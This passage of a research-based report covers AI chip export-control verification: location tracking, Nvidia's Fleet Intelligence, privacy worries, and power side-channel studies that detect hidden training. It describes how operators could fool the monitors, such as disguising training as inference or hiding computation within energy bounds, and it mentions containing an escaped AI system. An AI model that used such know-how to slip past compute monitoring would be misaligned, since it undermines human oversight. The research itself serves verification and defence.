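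By December 5, the bill was close to passage but not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill, giving congressional leaders the last approval they needed. Faisal describes the current version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". One of the accompanying bills would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, so Congress is adding location checks to the export ban rather than exempting chips that have them.

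In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

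Industry groups also worried that the bill would hurt American sales abroad. A group of companies disputed this in a letter reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters argue that exporters could sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia with less fear that the chips would end up in China, as O'Gara and colleagues had argued a year earlier. The argument depends on governments easing the rules for countries where the evidence is good, but BIS's November 2026 rule added license requirements for Malaysia and Indonesia.

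Nvidia has since provided some evidence that location checks are feasible. On November 30, it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States specializing in AI chip rentals to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips. The software already covered more than 100,000 data center chips. It uses information from the servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The requirement resembles the RAND workshop's idea of making HEMs a condition of sale. Nvidia has not said when it will start.

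Fleet Intelligence helps customers prove their compliance in BIS audits. A smuggler would not install it, but if a cloud company has promised to report on 5,000 chips and only 4,000 send reports, BIS knows where to send an inspector. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers containing its chips into China. The software's deployment shows that Nvidia can collect location reports at scale, but it provides little evidence about whether a determined owner could forge them.

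### Backdoors, privacy and government power

China has treated the American proposals as a security threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and publicly opposed adding any remote shutdown mechanism.

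A location check only requires the chip to sign a message and send it back, so it doesn't need a backdoor in the usual sense. But China has some reason to suspect that location checks could lead to remote control. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could help with "deactivating" chips that turn up in countries under export controls. A Chinese buyer has no obvious way to be sure that a chip that can report its location can't also be shut down remotely.

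Americans rejected a similar idea when their own government proposed it. In the 1990s the National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted voice calls but let government agencies listen if they showed they had the authority. The government argued that this would help stop terrorists. Critics objected to the loss of privacy and to technical weaknesses that could expose people's calls, and the chip never came into wide use.

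O'Gara and colleagues take this history as a warning. They propose monitoring only the most powerful AI hardware, which would leave out nearly everyone's devices. In 2023, high-end data center AI chips made up fewer than three in every million chips produced. Regulators might also use monitoring only to prevent catastrophes or threats to national security, and rely on ordinary penalties for lesser harms. This answers the fear of mass surveillance well as long as dangerous models need large data centers. If people could train such models on consumer devices, regulators would have to abandon this approach or monitor far more people, so O'Gara and colleagues recommend reviewing the rules at least once a year.

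Companies worry instead that reports about their chips could expose trade secrets. Governments would be even more reluctant to reveal what their armed forces were doing. Leaks could also speed up competition between AI developers, by spreading new techniques or by making each company fear that its rivals were catching up. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that chips should report only specific, agreed facts. For example, an auditor could test a model inside a trusted execution environment and learn whether it met a standard without being able to copy it. Location checks raise fewer of these concerns, because a chip's location reveals much less than a record of its work.

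Government abuse is harder to prevent with engineering. An agency that could monitor or switch off every large AI cluster would have great power over companies and the public, and would attract hackers. O'Gara and colleagues call for strict legal limits on who may see the information and what officials may do with it. They also note that authoritarian governments already have many other surveillance tools, so the additional harm is uncertain. A government could still ignore legal limits, and a later one could change them without touching the chips. FlexHEG's requirement that several parties sign any new rule would offer more protection if those parties remained independent of one another.

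## Verification from outside the chip: the 2025 framework and the 2026 measurements

Licenses, fixed sets and location checks all rely on the chip itself, so an owner who breaks the chip's security can defeat any of them. An inspector could instead attach separate equipment to the chip, or question the people who run it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) compared these options, drawing on a literature review and 18 expert interviews.

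Baker and colleagues addressed a harder problem than export control. Rival governments might agree to limit AI, but each would want proof that the other was complying, without having to hand over its own models, data or code. Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which leaves out universities and most companies.

### Declared and undeclared computing

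Baker and colleagues distinguish computing that an operator declares from computing that it doesn't. For declared work, an inspector has to confirm that the operator produced its models and their outputs as it described, and that the models, data and code meet the rules. A rule might require that a model pass a test of whether it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

To rule out undeclared work, the inspector has to account for the use of every known data center and search for hidden ones. A company could submit honest records of an approved training run while training a second model on spare chips or in an unreported warehouse. A power sensor on the known chips might reveal a second model trained on them, but it would not help find the warehouse.

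The framework has six layers of verification:

| Layer | What inspectors would use | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Secure boot, protected logs and similar features | The most detailed view of a chip's work | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices that copy the data passing between chips | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
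| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments | Can work with existing chips | Inspectors need separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
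| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted communications | One country can act alone | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers are largely independent. If two layers each missed a violation 20 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, both would miss it only 4 percent of the time. But some layers could fail for the same reason. A small, loyal group of conspirators could defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews, and a flaw in the trusted computers could affect the analysis of both taps and sensors.

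### Why on-chip evidence is hard to trust

Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features to leave the smallest margin of error, because a chip could log exactly which code it ran and which data it used, while a power meter gives only indirect evidence. But inspectors would have to trust a chip that a rival country may have designed or manufactured, running software that the operator controls. They would need a way to scan a finished chip and check that its circuits match the published design, which is still a research problem. Countries might also have to replace the insecure chips they already own.

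*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes how far current chips are from this standard. Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and someone with control of the server can forge or suppress the chip's counters. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects data while the chip processes it, does not cover advanced physical attacks. Researchers have broken it at low cost.

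Monfared and colleagues tested a method that doesn't rely on the counters. A remote computer sends the chip unpredictable puzzles and times the answers, which arrive later if the chip is busy with something else. The researchers present the timings as clues to how heavily the chip is being used, not as proof.

Baker and colleagues list the research governments would need before relying on either on-chip or off-chip verification. For on-chip verification, engineers would have to develop open, heavily vetted security designs, and chip companies would have to adopt them. Off-chip verification needs taps and sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. It also needs better analysis, including ways to predict how much power a declared job should use and to spot code written to fool a spot check. Baker and colleagues expect that operators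 could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend pilot programs and deliberate attempts to break the designs. The personnel-based layers could begin with less preparation.

### The H200 power study

About a year later, Gargiulo and Kulp tried one of the off-chip ideas on a single Nvidia H200. The engineering company Amodo Design hosts the chip on Side Channel Cloud, a platform that gives researchers remote access to AI chips with measuring equipment attached. An earlier MATS listing for Kulp's projects describes a similar setup with an oscilloscope on the power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip. Researchers run the AI model and read the sensors from the same software notebook, so they can match a change in the signal to the code that caused it.

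Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that goes around a power cable and senses changes in the current without cutting into the wire. In the arrangement they studied, the inspector owns the probe and the operator controls everything on the chip. They took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

The researchers tested 17 language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters. They used each model for inference, which means running it without training it, and for three forms of training. They recorded each model ten times on each of these four tasks, for a total of 680 recordings. Another 250 recordings came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting numbers, moving data and leaving the chip idle.

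Gargiulo and Kulp's detector first tests whether the chip is doing AI work, then whether that work is training or inference. It relies mainly on how the signal's power is spread across frequencies and does not use the signal's absolute strength. It correctly distinguished training, inference and other work 97 percent of the time on models they had left out when building it. Labeling every recording "training" would have been correct 55 percent of the time.

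Training differs from inference mainly in the optimizer update. During inference, data only passes forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and the optimizer update, which applies the changes. The update spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory and does little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference. With a test for this dip added, detectors still caught at least 98 percent of the disguised training when the particular disguise was new to the detectors. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

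An inspector might not need such a fast sensor. The detector was still right 95 percent of the time when it used only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second. The length of the recording could matter more, because a large training run might go more than five seconds between updates and a short recording could miss them all. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording in their study included a complete update.

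The inference in the study was also narrower than a commercial service's, because the models read prompts but did not generate replies. All the recordings came from one H200 at one site, so the 97 percent figure provides little evidence about other types of chip.

The operator's software cannot replace the probe's readings with an old recording, though it could do this with the chip's own power reports. But someone has to enter the data center to install the probe, protect it from tampering and probably keep watch over it. The method therefore suits only operators who have agreed to inspections.

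### False alarms in a large data center

The study does not give a false-alarm rate for a whole data center, but even a low rate could make most flags wrong. At an illustrative rate of 1 percent, a check of 100,000 chips doing permitted work would flag 1,000 of them. If another 100 chips were training a forbidden model and the detector flagged them all, only about one flag in 11 would be correct.

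Repeating the check would solve this if the errors were random, since a chip doing legitimate work would have only a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged three times in a row. Inspectors could also ignore isolated flags, because the projects that concern Baker and colleagues would involve thousands of chips at once. Neither remedy works if a legitimate job consistently resembles training. A company running that job on 5,000 chips would have thousands of them flagged on every check.

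In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) found an error of this kind when he tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on new recordings from an H200 that Amodo also hosts. The version that they had strengthened against disguises misclassified every recording of declared prompt-reading as training. The original version made that mistake only 2.4 percent of the time, but it missed one disguised training run entirely. This is a severe comparison, because Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters and his recording equipment was set up differently. Still, inspectors would face such differences whenever they took a detector to a new data center.

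Kimpson's own method tests whether the chip is doing anything other than its declared work. The inspector records the permitted activities, then flags any signal that doesn't resemble them. In 23.4 hours of recordings, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows containing forbidden training, disguised or not, though Kimpson had given it no examples of training. Used as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

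It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though an estimate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. The chip was also idle for most of that time and generated text for less than half an hour.

The monitor's accuracy depends on the inspector's recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson made them all in one session, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. If the inspector forgets to record a permitted activity, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, which makes the mistake obvious. Hidden training during the recording session is more dangerous, because the monitor can then fail to raise any alarm during later training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they run themselves.

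An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. A company that runs one model all day could declare its work fairly easily, but a cloud provider with hundreds of customers might have to record many activities.

### How much computing a power meter can miss

Recognizing a training workload is different from measuring how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden computing an operator could do while keeping the electricity reading plausible. This is difficult to determine because the energy a calculation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed and voltage, all of which the operator can choose.

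Suppose an inspector knows that the declared work took place and which number format it used. Honest operations could each use anywhere from r_min to r_max of energy. If the operator's actual cost is r_min, the inspector still has to accept a reading based on r_max, and the difference can power hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy] ÷ r_hidden

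Here r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use. On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for declared operations and as little as 0.51 for hidden ones. If declared work used 42 percent of a chip's capacity, the first term would allow hidden work equal to 90 percent of the chip's full capacity. Uncertainty about overhead, such as idle power, adds another 26 percentage points, for a total of 116 percent.

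The hidden work must also fit into the remaining 58 percent of the time. The A100 can process a simpler number format twice as fast, so in that time it could do 1.16 times the work it could normally do in the whole period. In this worst case, a power meter cannot rule out that much hidden work.

The calculation assumes the operator has every advantage at once, which may be impossible in practice. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of a chip's capacity without pushing the energy reading above a plausible level. The true limit for the A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

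Inspectors could lower the limit by rerunning the declared work on their own hardware, but they would also need to know the operator's clock speed, and no deployable method exists for checking it. If they could do both, and several further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's overhead held, the limit would fall to 0.059. Kimpson and colleagues did not extend their result to whole data centers. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 chips, the operator could hide the work of 5,900 chips, which is still enough for the kind of project Baker and colleagues want to detect.

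These limits concern total energy, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp used the pattern of the current over time. A meter might therefore detect training by its rhythm even when it could not measure how much had occurred. Kimpson, Baker and Graham took up this idea in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), looking for the repeating rhythm of training steps in the power draw of an entire building. One meter would be far easier to install than 100,000 probes. The method detected training hidden among declared inference in simulated power readings, but other equipment in a real building could produce similar rhythms.

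### When the signal contains private text

A sensor may also pick up information that the inspector is not supposed to have. Nuriyev and Kulp studied this risk in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). They asked whether someone could reconstruct the text just from knowing which experts the model had used.

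They used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 24 layers. Each layer routes every token to 4 of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 combinations. The model's vocabulary has about 201,000 tokens, so the expert selections from all 24 layers together can easily contain enough information to tell the tokens apart.

Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of web text, paired with records of which experts the model had used. On new passages of 32 tokens, the decoder's first guess was right for 91.2 percent of tokens. A simpler decoder that processed each token by itself was right for 63.1 percent, so the surrounding tokens helped considerably.

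The records came directly from the model, not from a physical sensor. A spy with a power probe would first have to infer which experts the chip was using, which Nuriyev and Kulp did not attempt. Earlier researchers had inferred expert choices from a chip's performance counters. Adding random errors to the records made the decoder less accurate but did not stop it from recovering text. But Nuriyev and Kulp had the complete record from all 24 layers, and they did not test whether a decoder trained on one model would work on another.

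*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) comes closer to a physical attack. It covers models that carry a compact memory from one token to the next and continually update it. Private information from a user's prompt persisted in this memory and affected the chip's power draw, where an outside observer could detect it.

This is a problem for inspectors, because a sensor that can recognize training might also help someone read customers' conversations. A slower sensor might not prevent that. Taking 38,000 readings a second was enough to recognize training 95 percent of the time. At that rate, a sensor would take about 16 readings per layer from a 24-layer model generating 100 tokens a second, since the model goes through 2,400 layers a second. It is still unclear whether those readings could distinguish one expert from another, especially on a chip handling many users'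 text together.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every cable that carries information into or out of a cluster. The taps would compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would hold the hash but could not read the traffic from it. They could later choose some of the traffic and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check it against the hash and test whether it complied with the rules. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps are meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving through the cables, so they would not directly show what the chips had done.

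### ISL's research program

ISL, which Kulp now runs, studies side channels both as a tool for inspectors and as a security problem. Its project listing at MATS covers chips, network switches, power supplies and chillers. Researchers look for unexpected ways to steal information from this equipment, monitor it for compliance or send secret messages through it. The goals include international verification, protecting model weights and users' text from foreign governments, and containing an AI system that has escaped human control.

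The same listing names the expert-selection and H200 studies as projects by earlier fellows, along with an August 2026 project on "logging for verification without leaking data". The logging project is the part of the program that most directly addresses the conflict between inspection and privacy.

Shielding could reduce leaks at their source. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, concludes that operators could afford the components needed to limit leaks to around kilobits per second per server rack or pod. At one kilobit per second, stealing a 200 GB model would take about 50 years. But a token from gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary needs at most 18 bits, so the same leak could carry more than 50 tokens of private text every second. Shielding would also block the signals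 that an inspector's antenna would pick up outside the rack. The inspector's sensors would have to go inside, and the inspector and the operator would have to agree on what the sensors could send out.
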